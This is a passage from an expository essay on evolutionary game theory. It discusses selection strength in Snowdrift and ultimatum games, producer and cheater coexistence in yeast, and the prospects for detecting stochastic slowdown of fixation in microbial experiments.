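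In many Snowdrift games, β stops at a finite value because being less sensitive to payoffs can be an advantage. In one example, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get nothing, and when only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets 0.1 and the defector 1.5. Suppose a player with β = 2 is cooperating while a player with β = 16 defects. The less sensitive player would lose only 0.1 by switching to defection, so it switches 45 percent of the time when it reconsiders. Once both are defecting, the more sensitive player soon switches to cooperation, and the less sensitive player gets 1.5. It would lose 0.5 by going back to cooperation, so it does that only 27 percent of the time when it reconsiders. It therefore spends more time in the position that favors it.

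In the simulation of this game, β settled well below 6, which is still too strong to count as weak selection in a large population. The model therefore explains why learning would be noisy, but it does not justify taking the limit in which β goes to zero.

### The objection to weak selection with frequent mutation

The student experiment suggests that people respond to payoffs too strongly for the one-third law to apply and explore too much for the rare-mutation method to work. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Schank and Miller (2026) raise a related objection to models that combine weak selection with high mutation rates. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Across many experiments, people offer 41.5 percent on average but are willing to accept 27.1 percent.

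Models with weak selection and frequent mutation can produce generous offers and a gap of this kind, though they often don't match the observed numbers. Schank and Miller object that such models lack a rationale for either assumption, especially for behavior as important to human survival as dividing resources. Their own model has no parameter for selection strength. Individuals reproduce once they have gathered enough resources and a minimum time has passed since they last reproduced. Generous offers evolve when the population is divided into groups, but not when it is well-mixed.

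The student experiment answers half of this objection for learned behavior, since it measured a high rate of exploration. That result does not help a model of genetic inheritance like Schank and Miller's, because genes don't mutate in a quarter of births.

The other half, weak selection, is harder to defend with laboratory data. The best defense is that an experiment probably exaggerates β. The students saw their neighbors' earnings after every round, could not talk, and had little else to guide them. In daily life, people often don't know how much an act of cooperation earned someone, and they copy others for many other reasons. But we can't infer from this how much smaller β is outside the laboratory. For a group of 16 with the same payoffs, β would have to be at least nine times smaller just to bring the product of N, β and the payoff gap down to 1.

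Another reply is that results from weak selection often remain useful when selection is stronger. In the table above, this holds for the long-run share of cooperators but not for the fixation probability.

### Yeast

Microbe populations, by contrast, are so large that even small payoff differences count. In 2009, Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden studied a well-known example of a measured game in baker's yeast. To feed on sucrose, yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks it down outside the cell. About 99 percent of the resulting sugar diffuses away, and any cell can use it. Cells that don't make the enzyme avoid the burden of producing it. Producers grow faster than non-producers when producers are rare and more slowly when they are common, so the two coexist as in the Snowdrift game.

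Drift matters little in such a culture. If producers have a fitness advantage s when rare and make up a share x* of the stable mixture, the barrier against losing them has height N·s·x*/2. Even in a small culture of N = 100,000 cells, with s = 0.01 and x* = 0.3 (illustrative values, not Gore and colleagues' measurements), the barrier is 150. Drift would then take on the order of e^150 generations to remove the producers, far longer than the age of the universe. Random fluctuations would move the producers' share by only about 1.7 percentage points around 30 percent. The barrier would fall to 1 only if the population shrank to fewer than 700 cells.

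Mutation and changes in the environment are thus much more likely than drift to end coexistence in yeast. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes a yeast in which coexistence depends on one feature of the environment, population density. Some cells form snowflake-shaped clusters, which settle faster in liquid. Single cells can attach to the clusters and settle with them without the burden of forming one. They do well at high density, where they often meet clusters. At low density they seldom meet clusters and struggle to persist, although they grow faster than clustered cells.

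This interaction also resembles a Snowdrift game, but its payoffs depend on cell density. In the Moran process, a larger population has less drift but the same payoffs, whereas adding cells to a flask without adding liquid changes the payoffs.

### Chance in large microbial populations

A large population doesn't remove chance altogether, because each new mutation still starts in a single cell, as *Quantifying stochastic establishment of mutants in microbial adaptation* stresses.

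Neutral mutations can also take over without drift. *Molecular Clock of Neutral Mutations in a Fitness-Increasing Evolutionary Process* tracked 128 mutations that spread through a population of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* as it adapted to heat. Neutral mutations accumulated at a steady rate, as they would under drift, but they spread by hitchhiking. Occasionally a cell acquired a beneficial mutation, and when its descendants took over, they carried along all the neutral mutations it already had.

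Hitchhiking leaves the fixation probability of a neutral mutation at 1/N, because every cell is equally likely to get the beneficial mutation. But it makes the takeover much faster than the N generations drift would take. A steady rate of neutral change is therefore not evidence that takeovers are slow, and a model that follows only one trait can give the correct fixation probability but a very inaccurate takeover time.

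### Looking for the slowdown

In 2012, Altrock and colleagues hoped that experimenters would look for stochastic slowdown in systems where the strength of selection and the fitness function are known. Theorists have since found the effect in more models, for example in *Fixation times on directed graphs*, but no one seems to have reported it in an experiment.

The student experiment could not have shown it. Spontaneous switching prevented lasting takeovers, and a game with equal gains from switching has no slowdown.

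Microbes are a better prospect because researchers can run many populations side by side. *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs* simulated five connected populations with a bottleneck of about 100 cells each, one of them starting with only mutants, which have an effective fitness advantage of 1 percent. The mutants take over the whole population 86 percent of the time if it is well-mixed, but only 38 percent of the time if the five populations form a star. Experiments with as few as 16 replicates of each arrangement should reveal this difference and would also give the fixation times.

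Detecting a 4 percent slowdown would be much harder, because it requires averaging about 700 successful takeovers. The population would also have to be small, because a nearly neutral takeover among 10,000 cells lasts about 10,000 generations, or almost three years at ten generations a day. With 100 cells it would last about ten days. But if the fixation probability is 2.3 times the neutral value, as it was near the slowest point in the twenty-person example, only about one mutant in 43 would take over. An experimenter would need to start about 30,000 populations, each with a single mutant whose advantage shrinks as it spreads.
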